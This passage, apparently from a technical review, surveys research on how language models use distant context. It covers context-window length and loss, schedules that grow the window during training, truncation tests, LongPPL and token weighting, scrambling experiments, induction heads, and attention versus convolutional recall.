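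Neither experiment matched computation across window lengths. In Uzunoglu and colleagues' runs, the 750-million-parameter model took 36 GPU-hours with a 512-token window, 54 with 8,192 and 118 with 32,768. In the GPU-hours used for the longest window, the model with the shortest could have processed about three times as many tokens. Matching the number of tokens therefore favoured the long windows, but they still performed worse.

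### Why long inputs might weaken short-text prediction

Uzunoglu and colleagues propose that a model stores less knowledge in its weights when the answer is often available in its input. A model that reads a whole biography can copy the subject's birthplace from the first page. If it sees only one paragraph, it can predict the birthplace only if it learned it during training. They prove that the minimum amount of task information the weights must hold to reach a given loss can't rise as the window grows, since a predictor can always ignore extra text. The proof shows that a model could perform as well with less stored knowledge, but not that training produces such a model.

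Their most direct evidence comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower task. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions, each preceded by eight short documents. All eight documents supported the correct answer for some models and came from an unrelated subject for others. The table gives the average accuracy of two of the models over four subjects.

| Test condition | 0.6B, unrelated documents in training | 0.6B, relevant documents | 14B, unrelated documents | 14B, relevant documents |
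|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting documents | 47.7% | 73.8% | 86.3% | 89.8% |
| No documents | 28.6% | 23.2% | 64.7% | 58.4% |
| Misleading documents | 25.6% | 8.9% | 43.0% | 28.5% |

Training with relevant documents made both models better at using documents, worse without them and easier to mislead. Adding eight irrelevant documents at test time didn't restore the accuracy lost without documents, so the unfamiliar format wasn't the only cause of the drop. Misleading documents did more damage when fine-tuning changed only the attention layers than when it changed only the feed-forward layers, which other researchers have linked to stored facts.

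This is good evidence that training with helpful context can make a model rely on that context, but weaker evidence about pretraining on novels. Another language model had written the documents to support the correct answer, whereas earlier chapters of a novel rarely reveal the next word so directly. In the pretraining runs, longer windows shifted the updates away from feed-forward layers and towards attention, as the theory predicts, but this shift only indirectly indicates how much a model has stored.

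A simpler explanation is that models trained on long inputs get little practice predicting from short ones. The WikiSPAN passages average 504 tokens. With a 512-token window, nearly all training predictions use fewer preceding tokens than that, but with a 32,768-token window only about 1.5 percent do. Kaplan and colleagues' long-input models similarly had little practice on the first few tokens.

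To test for side effects of length, Uzunoglu and colleagues filled long windows with 512-token pieces of different books, separated by a special token. The loss then hardly changed with window length, and they conclude that both the improvement and the decline require related distant text. But after each separator the model has only a short stretch of relevant text to predict from, so these windows provide plenty of the short-context practice that a continuous 32,768-token passage lacks. The control therefore doesn't show whether the decline comes from too little practice or from missing knowledge. Giving the long-window models a little extra training on short inputs and then testing them on short inputs might, since a model should make up for missing practice faster than for missing knowledge.

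Models trained with 2,048-token windows predicted an 88-token LAMBADA passage better than those trained with 512-token windows, even though the passage fits into the smallest window. Something they learned from longer passages must have carried over to short ones, so practice alone doesn't explain the initial improvement.

Finished models give mixed evidence on whether a longer context window hurts performance. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared short-window and long-window versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 3, and the long-window version did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. In contrast, Xiong and colleagues found that Llama 2's MMLU scores rose after training on long inputs, from 68.9 to 71.7 for the 70-billion-parameter model and from 45.3 to 47.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model. In all these cases, the long-window version had also received more training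 on different data, so neither study isolates the effect of the window. Xiong and colleagues attribute their gains to the extra computation and the new data.

### More data favours a longer window

Shi and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence that a longer window can hurt prediction, because they measured each model's loss with the window it had trained on. Models with windows beyond a certain length did worse, even though they could use the extra text.

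One study trained a six-layer GPT-2 model on 200 to 750 million tokens of long web documents, stopping when the loss on unseen text began to rise. For each amount of data, one context window gave the lowest loss, and that window grew with the amount of data.

In their explanation, the conditional entropy falls as the window length l grows, but the model's extra loss above it rises, because longer contexts differ from one another in more ways, and a model needs more examples to cover them equally well. Shi and colleagues write the extra loss as a constant plus

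A(l)/D^a(l)

where D is the number of training tokens and the exponent a(l) gets smaller as the window gets longer. A long-window model therefore improves more slowly with data. As an illustration with invented exponents, suppose the lowest possible loss falls as l^(−0.5) towards its limit, and the extra loss grows as l^0.5/D^0.3. Their sum is lowest when l is proportional to D^0.3, so ten times as much data doubles the best window.

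In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, the amount of training data limits how far back a model can make use of text, and text beyond that limit neither helps nor hurts. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that this extra text can make predictions worse, presumably because a model with too little data learns coincidental patterns in distant text.

Experiments on artificial data confirmed the effect. Each answer depended on whether two particular bits in the input were the same. When training data was limited, simple feed-forward networks often did best with a window too short to include all the relevant bits. A longer window can never raise the best possible loss on this data, so any increase in loss must have come from the difficulty of learning. But these networks have to learn separately about every position, so extra input hinders them more than it does a transformer.

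The largest training set in the language experiment had 750 million tokens, while developers now train models on trillions. If the best window keeps growing with data, then for these models it may be longer than any practical window. The result matters most to developers training on small or specialized collections of text, who might otherwise assume that the longest practical window is best.

Model size seems to have a similar effect on how much text a trained model can use. Shi and colleagues gave Qwen3 chat models a long list of words, hid part of it, and asked for the most common words. Larger models did better and could use more of the list before extra text began to lower their accuracy. When the task was to track the values of variables, however, accuracy kept improving as more text was visible.

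### Starting short and lengthening later

If short windows are cheaper and distant text is useful only to a model that has already learned a lot, it makes sense to lengthen the window during training. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Scaling Laws*, derived a schedule from this idea. They first trained models with different fixed windows and fitted the loss E of each to the computation C spent on it:

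E = a·(C + d)^(−b) + c

The constants a, b, c and d differ between windows. Inverting the formula gives the computation needed to reach any loss, and the slope of the inverted formula gives the computation needed per small reduction in loss. The schedule always uses the window that needs the least computation for the next reduction. For a 138-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia and books, short windows were the most efficient at first and longer ones later. Following the schedule took up to 40 percent less computation than training with a fixed window.

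Anagnostidis and colleagues tested each model at its own window length, so the saving applies to the loss a user would get with the long window. The saving doesn't account for the preliminary runs needed to find the schedule, and they didn't lower the learning rate towards the end of training, although developers normally do. They found the largest gains early in training and don't expect a better final model if computation is unlimited.

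The schedule in *SkyLadder* is simpler and requires no preliminary fits. The inputs stay at full length, but a mask divides them into blocks and lets each token attend only to earlier tokens in its block. The block length at training step t is

w(t) = min(w_e, w_s + ⌊t/8⌋)

where w_s is the starting length, w_e is the final length and the brackets mean rounding down. With a start of 32 tokens and a final length of 8,192, the blocks grow by one token every eight steps and reach full length after about 64 of the 100 billion training tokens.

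A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 50.0 percent on nine standard tests, compared with 46.3 percent for one that used the full window throughout. When attention couldn't cross page boundaries, the improvement was smaller, from 47.4 to 49.3 percent. Across the experiments, the schedule made training up to 22 percent faster. On tests of long inputs, the average fell from 15.3 to 14.3 percent in the first comparison and rose from 13.0 to 13.2 percent in the second. All four scores are low, so they are weak evidence about whether introducing long contexts late in training harms a model's ability to use them.

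Xiong and colleagues tested a single switch from short to long inputs at a larger scale. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 32,768-token inputs from the start, and switched others from 4,096 tokens to that length after 20, 40 or 80 percent of training. Switching at 80 percent reduced computation by 40 percent and gave slightly lower perplexity than training on long inputs throughout (7.59 versus 7.67 on web pages, and 6.49 versus 6.52 on books). After the switch, the models adapted to the longer inputs within a few thousand steps.

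Long documents seem to matter less for this step than one might expect. When Xiong and colleagues removed most of the long texts from the data for the extra training, their model kept most of its improvement on long-document tasks.

Average loss makes the late switch look slightly better than it is. On Qasper, where the model has to find answers in a research paper, the score was 28.6 with long inputs throughout, 28.1 with the switch at 20 percent, and 25.0 with the switch at 80 percent. Scores on the other three document tasks changed by less than half a point between the first and last of these schedules. One test is limited evidence, but the drop suggests that a model can learn to predict long texts well on average before it has had enough practice at finding particular details in them.

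## Removing context from trained models

A truncation test compares a trained model's prediction of a token from the full preceding text with its prediction of the same token from only the last k tokens. Because the comparison is made token by token, it can show how often distant text matters, which an average loss can't.

The share of predictions that stay the same after earlier text is removed depends heavily on what counts as the same prediction. Researchers have compared the model's top guess, its whole probability distribution, and the probability it gives to the actual next token, with and without the removed text.

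### How often the top guess survives

*Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the minimal context length of a prediction as the smallest number of preceding tokens that lets the model predict the next token correctly and confidently. A prediction is correct if the model's top guess is the token that comes next, and confident if that guess leads the second most likely token by at least 0.2 in probability. In the example of Ana and the ignition, the prediction fails this test after five words, when the model gives "ignition" a probability of 0.10, and passes after eleven, when the probability is 0.60.

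They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B on six collections of text. They used the first 1,000 tokens of each Reddit story, news article and Wikipedia article, and 6,000 to 7,000 tokens of each US government report, meeting transcript and book chapter. They sampled 100 positions in each of 100 documents per collection and kept those where the model's prediction was correct and confident. For each position they kept, they showed the model only the preceding 32 tokens, then lengthened the window by 16 tokens at a time for short documents and 64 for long ones until the model passed.

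In the long documents, 75 to 80 percent of these predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens, about 70 English words. The frequency of longer requirements fell roughly as a power of their length, with an exponent between 1.5 and 2. At that rate, the share of predictions that need more than a given number of tokens falls to between a tenth and a third of its previous value when that number grows tenfold. The pattern was similar in eight languages, in code, in medical and mathematical texts, and for smaller Llama models and the newer Qwen3 8B.

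This is good evidence that nearby text is enough for most of a model's easy predictions. Vakilian and colleagues tested only predictions that the model got right with confidence, to keep the models' own errors out of the measurement, and they acknowledge that other tokens have no minimal context length. If a model were confidently right about half of all tokens, the finding would mean that 96 tokens of context are enough for roughly 40 percent of all tokens. It would not show how much distant text helps with the harder half, where it might raise the probability of an unexpected name from 1 percent to 5.

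The window sizes are also coarse. Since the smallest window had 32 tokens, the test can't distinguish a prediction that needs three tokens from one that needs 30. In long documents the next window had 96 tokens, so "at most 96" means that the model passed with either 32 or 96 tokens.

The pass mark can understate or overstate how much context a prediction needs. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.60 after 32 tokens passes, even if the full text would raise that probability to 0.99 and reduce the loss by 0.5 nats. A prediction whose lead grows from 0.19 to 0.21 with a longer window counts as needing that window, although it has hardly changed.

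### Comparing whole distributions

Vakilian and colleagues also ran a stricter test, which looks for the shortest window that gives nearly the same probabilities as the full text. It doesn't require knowing which token comes next, so it also works for predictions that are uncertain or wrong. They measured the difference between two distributions p and q with the Jensen–Shannon distance:

JSD(p, q) = √(½·KL(p‖m) + ½·KL(q‖m)), where m = (p + q)/2

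KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the distance is zero if the distributions are identical. These are the shares of predictions that passed each test with Llama 3.

| Text | Window | Correct, confident top guess | Similar distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | up to 96 tokens | 75% | 36% |
| News articles | up to 64 tokens | 81% | 45% |
| Wikipedia | up to 64 tokens | 78% | 32% |

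By this measure, most predictions change noticeably when the model is given only the last 64 or 96 tokens. A short window is still the most common requirement, but it is much less common than the first test suggests.

With a distance limit of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the results are flatter and sometimes have two peaks. Many predictions match at the shortest window, and many others match only when the model sees nearly the whole text. The second peak is weak evidence for long-range dependence, because it comes mainly from texts of no more than 200 tokens. In long documents, the models rarely needed the full text. But the shortest window in the main version of this test was 10 percent of the text, or 600 tokens in a 6,000-token document. A match at that window therefore doesn't mean that a short context was enough.

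The looser limit allows differences that matter for loss. Suppose only two next tokens are possible, and the full text raises the probability of one from 0.6 to 0.8. The distance between the two predictions is about 0.16, which is within the limit of 0.2 but not 0.1. If that token comes next, the full text lowers its loss by 0.29 nats.

### How loss can fall while top guesses stay the same

The example below uses invented probabilities to compare a model's predictions for 100 tokens with a short window and with the full text. The last column gives each group's contribution to the fall in average loss.

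| Number of tokens | Top guess | Probability of the actual token, short window | Probability, full text | Fall in average loss, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | right both times | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.015 |
| 38 | wrong both times | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.036 |
| 2 | wrong, then right | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.050 |

Only two of the 100 top guesses become right, but the average loss falls by 0.10 nats and the perplexity by nearly 10 percent. Half of the improvement comes from tokens where the top guess stayed right or stayed wrong. Measured by minimal context length, 60 of the 62 correct predictions need only the short window. This measure excludes the 38 wrong predictions, although they provide more than a third of the improvement.

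The slow fall in loss that Scheibner and colleagues measured over thousands of tokens is therefore compatible with a high share of top guesses staying the same when earlier text is removed. Truncation tests on loss find such a fall in some models but not in others.

*Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) found that the models made almost no use of it. The study tested the Routing Transformer, which has 490 million parameters and accepts 8,192 tokens, on about 220,000 tokens from PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919. The model's overall perplexity stopped improving after about 2,000 tokens of context. A variant with only local attention levelled off at about 1,000.

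More distant text did improve predictions of some tokens. About a tenth of the sampled tokens had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, and the Routing Transformer's predictions of these kept improving as the context grew to 8,000 tokens. The model also used distant chapter headings to predict the next chapter number. When the researchers changed a heading 2,300 tokens back from "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V", the model's loss on the "V" of the real Chapter V rose by more than 10 nats. For rare tokens, perplexity fell only from about 1,200 to 1,180 as the context grew from 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, then rose again. Distant text helped more with novels and other continuous narratives than with magazines and textbooks.

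The plateau reflects the model's limits more than the nature of books. Sun and colleagues pasted an exact copy of the passage to be predicted into the earlier text, which should make the passage easy to predict no matter how far back the copy is. The copy helped greatly when it was within 512 tokens and not at all when it was more than 2,000 tokens away. Only the top two of the model's 22 layers had attention heads that could search the whole input, which may be why the model made such poor use of distant text.

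Later models kept improving as context grew on books from the same collection. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, tested three models with 6 or 7 billion parameters and context windows of at least 100,000 tokens on six long books. Yi-6B's loss fell by 0.09 nats, from 2.105 with 2,000 tokens of context to 2.015 with 64,000. (The paper calls these figures perplexity, but its formula leaves out the final exponential.) Each doubling of context lowered the loss by less than the one before, from 0.027 nats for the first to 0.009 for the last.

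Hu and colleagues also counted how many tokens became easier or harder to predict each time the context doubled. Between 40 and 55 percent became easier. The researchers conclude that distant text helps predict a large share of tokens, not just a few that refer back to earlier events.

That conclusion is too strong, because 35 to 46 percent of tokens became harder to predict. The count includes changes of any size, and almost any change to the input shifts a model's probabilities slightly. Among the tokens whose probability changed, only 52 to 55 percent became easier, not much more than the 50 percent expected by chance. The counts don't show whether average loss fell because of small gains on many tokens or large gains on a few.

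Repetition seems to explain part of the gain. For each predicted token, Hu and colleagues counted how often the five-token sequence ending in that token occurred in the original and in the added context. The more the added text increased this count, the more the prediction tended to improve, with rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.53. Predictions improved more for nouns and adjectives than for function words such as "of" and "the".

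The studies disagree about which tokens in a word benefit most from distant text. When a word consists of several tokens, Hu and colleagues found larger gains on the first, which the model has to predict without seeing any of the word. Sun and colleagues found a clearer benefit for the later tokens. Vakilian and colleagues saw no meaningful difference, perhaps because they excluded uncertain predictions, which often include the first token of an unusual name.

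Hu and colleagues also found that longer contexts made the models more confident even when their top guess was wrong, and suggested that this overconfidence may partly explain the falling loss. Confidence alone is an unlikely explanation, because the loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If a model's probabilities already match how often it is right, making them more extreme raises its average loss. The extra confidence could lower the loss only if the models had been underconfident with shorter contexts.

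### Measuring loss only where distant text matters

*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* suggested that perplexity may measure only how well a model handles local text. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) developed LongPPL to correct for this in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?* LongPPL calculates perplexity only on tokens that distant text helps the model predict.

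To find these key tokens, a separate language model, the evaluator, predicts every token twice, once from the full preceding text and once from a short stretch of it. A token x qualifies if

log p(x | full text) − log p(x | short text) > 2

and

log p(x | full text) > −2

The first condition requires the full text to make the token at least 7.4 times as likely. The second excludes tokens that are very hard to predict even with the full text. The evaluator therefore gives a key token a probability above 13.5 percent with the full text and below 13.5 percent without it. The perplexity of the model under test is then calculated only on these tokens.

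Fang and colleagues checked the rule on LongEval, a test in which the model must return the number on a named line of a long list. Most tokens in the answer only repeat the wording of the question, and the rule separated them from the tokens of the number with 98.2 percent accuracy. When the list grew from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, Yi-6B's accuracy dropped from 100 to 48 percent. Its perplexity on the number rose from 1.49 to 2.08, while that on the surrounding words rose only from 2.15 to 2.24.

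Few tokens in ordinary text qualify. In government reports, fewer than 10 percent met the first condition. Vakilian and colleagues applied a similar rule to shorter stretches of government reports, with a short context of 32 tokens and a stricter second condition. About 5 percent of tokens qualified, judging by the accuracy figures they give for a detector of such tokens.

Fang and colleagues tested LongPPL by computing it for nine models on 50 government reports, with a short context of 4,096 tokens, and comparing it with the models' scores on three sets of long-context tasks. Lower perplexity is better, so a useful measure should have a correlation close to −1 with the scores.

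| Measure | LongBench (mixed tasks) | LongEval (finding lines) | RULER (synthetic tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Perplexity on repeated word sequences | −0.41 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

This is a large improvement, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary perplexity because the perplexity ranking partly reflects vocabulary size. The five models derived from Mistral or Llama 2 have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and the five lowest perplexities, from 3.67 to 4.47. The other four have larger vocabularies and perplexities of about 5 or more. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) also cites work by Lu and colleagues, who defend perplexity as a measure of long-context ability.

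Vocabulary doesn't explain the whole difference. Among the five models with small vocabularies, FILM-7B has the worst ordinary perplexity but the second-best LongPPL, the measure that tracks the task scores.

The method depends on both of its conditions and on a capable evaluator. Without the second condition, the correlation with LongBench fell to −0.34. When each model selected its own key tokens, most received nearly the same score, because a model that misses a distant connection also leaves the affected token out of its test. Llama 3.1 8B worked about as well as an evaluator with 72 billion parameters. But LongPPL can't show that a new model uses distant text in ways the evaluator can't, because the test leaves out any connection the evaluator misses. Nine models are also a small sample for such precise correlations.

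LongPPL is less useful when a text has few long-range connections. Qiao and colleagues found that it sometimes became extremely large on texts with fewer than ten key tokens, so they skipped those texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares different styles of step-by-step reasoning. In that comparison, LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. The reasoning texts were short, so they contained little distant text.

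### Giving these tokens more weight in training

Ordinary training also averages the loss over all tokens, so the few that depend on distant text have little influence on what the model learns. Fang and colleagues propose multiplying each token's loss by the ratio of its probability given the full text to its probability given the short text, capped at 5. A token that is three times as likely given the full text gets a weight of 3, and one that is about as likely either way gets a weight of about 1.

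They used this to train Llama 2 7B further on books, in inputs of 32,000 tokens. After 200 steps, the model scored 46 percent on LongEval, compared with 24 percent for ordinary training. The difference was smaller on LongBench (28.2 compared with 26.9), and the average score on six tests with short texts was the same. When they trained on scientific papers instead, the LongEval score rose only from 14 to 16 percent. Computing the second set of probabilities made training take about 80 percent longer, so comparing the methods after an equal number of steps favours the new one.

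*Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) illustrates the idea with a passage from *One Hundred Years of Solitude* in which the character Melquíades reappears after about 10,000 tokens. The model's loss on "Mel", the first token of the name, was 4.84 nats with 8,000 tokens of context and 3.76 with 32,000. The longer context raised the probability of the whole name about fivefold, from about 0.4 to 2.2 percent. At these losses, "Mel" would still fail both of LongPPL's conditions, so the key tokens can omit tokens whose prediction improves with distant context but remains uncertain.

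Their weights depend on the absolute difference between the two losses, so a token also counts more if the model predicts it worse with the longer context. They reason that the long-context model can probably still learn such a token. They extended Llama 3 8B from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of context by training on books, and compared several versions. The versions below compute the loss on either all tokens or only those with the highest scores. The short-context predictions come either from the model being trained, with its input shortened, or from a frozen copy of the original.

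| Tokens that count | Source of short-context predictions | MMLU (short exam questions) | LongBench | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally | none | 63.4 | 44.4 | 89.9 |
| Top 20%, by absolute difference | model in training | 60.2 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
| Top 40%, by absolute difference | frozen copy | 63.7 | 45.1 | 90.4 |
| Top 40%, by gain from longer context | frozen copy | 59.3 | 43.8 | 85.3 |

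Concentrating training on a fifth of the tokens gave the best LongBench score but lowered the MMLU score by about three points, probably because the model is never trained on the first 8,000 tokens of each input. Those tokens have the same context in both predictions, so the difference between the predictions is zero. The frozen copy avoids this because its predictions differ from the trained model's even when both are given the same text.

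The last row of the table shows that training only on tokens that distant text helps predict did worse than ordinary training on all three tests, including those with long inputs. Helm and colleagues explain that the longer context had only slightly improved the predictions of many selected tokens, as is usual for tokens late in a text, and that the selection left out everything the model had yet to learn. The successful versions improved the long-context scores by only about half a point to two points, so weighting all tokens equally is probably not the main obstacle to using distant text.

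Developers can apply the same comparison to whole documents. *Beyond Length* describes LongFilter, which selects training texts where a longer context most improves the model's predictions. LongFilter improved Llama 3 8B's long-context scores when researchers extended the model's window from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens.

Vakilian and colleagues instead adjust the next-token probabilities while the model generates text. If the prediction from the last 32 tokens differs enough from the prediction from the full text, their method further raises the probabilities of the tokens that the full text made more likely. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, this raised the score for word overlap with the correct answers from 24.0 to 32.0 for Llama 3 8B and from 33.6 to 38.5 for Qwen2 7B.

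The adjustment adds no new text, so the models may have already picked up relevant information from the story but given it too little weight. But the ordinary answers came from random sampling among likely tokens, and boosting some of those tokens also makes the sampling less random, which could explain part of the gain. Comparing the adjusted answers with ones that always use the most likely token would show how much of the gain comes from better use of the story.

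## What attention takes from distant text

Truncation tests show how much a model relies on distant text, but not which features of it matter. The model's predictions might depend on the exact words, a few names, or only the general subject. Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by altering the distant text and by finding the parts of the network that use it.

### Scrambling text for a finished model

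In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), Khandelwal, He and colleagues tested an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that many language models used before transformers. Given only the last 150 words of news text or the last 250 words of Wikipedia text, the model had a perplexity about 1 percent higher than with all the preceding text. They estimated that the model could use about 200 words of context.

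Khandelwal and colleagues then shuffled the words in one 20-word stretch at a time. This raised the loss a lot when the stretch was the most recent 20 words, and very little when it was further back. Shuffling or reversing everything more than 50 words back had no effect on the loss, but replacing those words with random text did raise it. The LSTM apparently used which words appeared far back, but not their order. The researchers concluded that it kept only rough information about the topic of the distant text.

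Newer models use word order at longer distances. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* reports tests of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on ten collections of text from six language families. The tests lengthened the context in steps, once with the words in their original order and once with the same words scrambled, and compared how much each version improved prediction. The advantage of the original order fell roughly as 1/d with the distance d, and was still positive at nearly 1,000 tokens.

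With an exact 1/d decline, the 900 tokens between 100 and 1,000 back would contribute as much in total as the 90 tokens between 10 and 100 back. The average exponent is close to that, at 1.04, when gains are measured in perplexity. In nats it is 1.18, so each tenfold range of distance contributes about two thirds as much as the nearer one before it.

### Retraining a model for each alteration

In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) objected to altering text only at test time. A model may predict badly from scrambled text because the scrambling destroyed useful information, or just because it never saw such text in training. Khandelwal and colleagues had acknowledged that their losses would probably be lower if the model had trained on altered text.

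O'Connor and Andreas therefore trained a new GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia articles for each alteration. In each case they altered 512 tokens of earlier text and left the more recent text alone. They measured the damage as a share of what those 512 tokens were worth:

ablated information = (L_altered − L_full) / (L_none − L_full)

L_full is the loss with the original 512 tokens, L_none is the loss without them, and L_altered is the loss with the altered version. Suppose the loss is 3.24 nats without the extra text, 3.20 with it, and 3.21 with its words shuffled. The extra text lowers the loss by 0.04 nats and shuffling removes 0.01 of that reduction, so the ablated information is 25 percent. At 100 percent, the altered text would not lower the loss at all.

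The mid-range condition measured the loss on the first 256 tokens after the altered text. The long-range condition measured it on the next 256, so at least 256 tokens of intact text separated those tokens from the altered text.

| What the model received instead of the original 512 tokens | Information lost, mid-range | Information lost, long-range |
|---|---|---|
| The same sentences in random order | 17% | 14% |
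| Words shuffled within groups of three | 14% | 41% |
| All words shuffled | 41% | 84% |
| Nouns only | 20% | below 0% |
| Names and quantities only | 39% | 31% |
| The 512 tokens that came before them in the source | 55% | 69% |

Word order mattered a lot, even hundreds of tokens back, but sentence order mattered little. A transformer seems to use phrases from distant text, while the LSTM used only individual words.

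Freely shuffling the words within each sentence removed 55 percent of the usable information in the long-range condition, and keeping only nouns removed 20 percent in the mid-range condition. Both results exceed the figure in the paper's abstract, which is less than 15 percent for each alteration at both ranges. That figure fits some of the milder alterations better.

These are also percentages of a small quantity. Lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4 percent, or 0.04 nats, so a tenth of the information is about 0.004 nats. The negative figure is another reason for caution, because deleting words can't add information, yet the models predicted better in the long-range condition without the function words. O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the shorter text reduced overfitting. A larger model with more training data might have used the deleted words.

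Deleting words did far more damage when the model had not been retrained on text altered that way, although the remaining words contained just as much information. Unfamiliar input probably affects the 1/d result too. Scrambled distant text barely helped Llama and Mistral, whereas the retrained models still got 59 percent of the mid-range benefit and 16 percent of the long-range benefit from fully shuffled words. Some of the effect attributed to word order in the 1/d result may therefore come from the models' unfamiliarity with scrambled text.

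### How an induction head copies

Much of the benefit of distant text comes from repetition, and researchers have found a mechanism in transformers that exploits it. An induction head is an attention head that continues a sequence the text has already contained. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and has now reached another "Mrs". If each word is one token, the copying works like this:

1. In an early layer, a different head attends from every token to the one just before it and adds that token's identity to the current vector. The vector at "Dursley" now records that "Mrs" came before it.
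2. In a later layer, the induction head at the new "Mrs" produces a query that matches keys recording a preceding "Mrs". The earlier "Dursley" gets most of the attention.
3. The head copies the identity of the attended token into the current vector, which raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training, but it can also mislead the model. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter". Once a model had formed induction heads, it predicted "Potter" worse than before.

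"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined 34 transformers at many points during training. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it, formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. In the same interval, the drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token of an input grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. One-layer models formed no induction heads, because these need an earlier layer to record which token precedes each position, and their drop in loss grew little.

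The timing could be a coincidence, or some third change could have caused both. So Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to mix the previous token's key into each token's key, which performs the first step without an extra layer. One-layer models then showed the improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier in training.

They also switched off individual heads in small trained models. In models with attention but no feed-forward networks, almost all of the improvement came from induction heads. The result was less clear in models with feed-forward networks. They didn't run this test on their large models, and they describe the evidence that induction heads provide most of the improvement there as correlational.

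Later experiments have filled part of this gap. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removed attention heads from 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the improvement more than removing function-vector heads, which carry information about the task a prompt demonstrates. The difference was smaller in larger models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in three further models, and finds that induction heads matter more for predicting tokens later in the text.

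The effect of removing induction heads depends on how many are removed. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their performance to chance on artificial sequences they were learning from their input. Removing as many other heads had little effect. But in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing just the strongest induction head clearly reduced copying in only three of eight small models. Removing the feed-forward network in the same layer had a similar or larger effect, so copying doesn't depend on attention alone.

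Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, changed the training instead. They trained two transformers with 1 billion parameters on the Pile. For one, they left out the loss on every token that completed a pair of tokens already present in the input, which was 31.7 percent of all tokens. After 5,000 steps, this model continued a repeated random sequence 13 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for the ordinary model. Leaving out the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens made no real difference.

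During training, the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens rose suddenly in the ordinary model, as usual, but shrank in the model trained without repeated pairs. On tokens that copying can't predict, however, the two models improved by statistically indistinguishable amounts. The standard measure of how much context helps over this range therefore seems to reflect mostly copying.

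The intervention probably exaggerates how much prediction suffers without copying. After a repeated token, the altered model's loss counted only if something new came next, so training rewarded it for predicting that the text would not repeat itself. Şahin and colleagues did find that the model became less likely to repeat natural text as training went on.

Induction heads may also take longer to form on long inputs. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a simplified transformer and task, the time needed grows with the square of the input's length. If this holds for full-size models, it could partly explain why training on short windows first saves computation.

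### How much of attention's advantage is recall

If attention is best at copying, models without it should fall behind mainly on repeated text. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training 17 models on the Pile. Most of the alternatives to attention combined tokens with convolutions, which give each earlier position a weight that depends on its distance.

They selected tokens that completed a pair of tokens already present in the input. They excluded pairs that had occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data, since a model could know those without the earlier text. That left 6.4 percent of all tokens. These are the losses, in nats, of four models with about 360 million parameters.

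| Model | All tokens | Tokens that complete an earlier pair | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2.25 | 0.69 | 2.36 |
| RWKV | 2.28 | 1.34 | 2.35 |
| Hyena | 2.31 | 1.34 | 2.38 |
| Plain long convolution | 2.57 | 2.59 | 2.57 |

RWKV was 0.65 nats worse than attention on the repeated pairs and slightly better on everything else, so recall explains its entire deficit. Averaged over the models, recall accounted for 82 percent of the gap. (The paper gives 98 percent for this Hyena model, although its losses imply about 70. Correcting that would lower the average by a few points at most.) Even a much larger Hyena model, with 1.4 billion parameters, had a loss of 1.23 nats on the repeated pairs, compared with 0.88 for an attention model with 70 million.

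Arora and colleagues explain that the same pair can recur after ten tokens or a thousand, and a filter with fixed weights can't adjust. Attention finds the earlier occurrence by its content. A simple convolutional model outperformed the transformer when they added attention only at repeated pairs and in fewer than a tenth of its layers. This is strong evidence that the convolutional model's weakness was recall.

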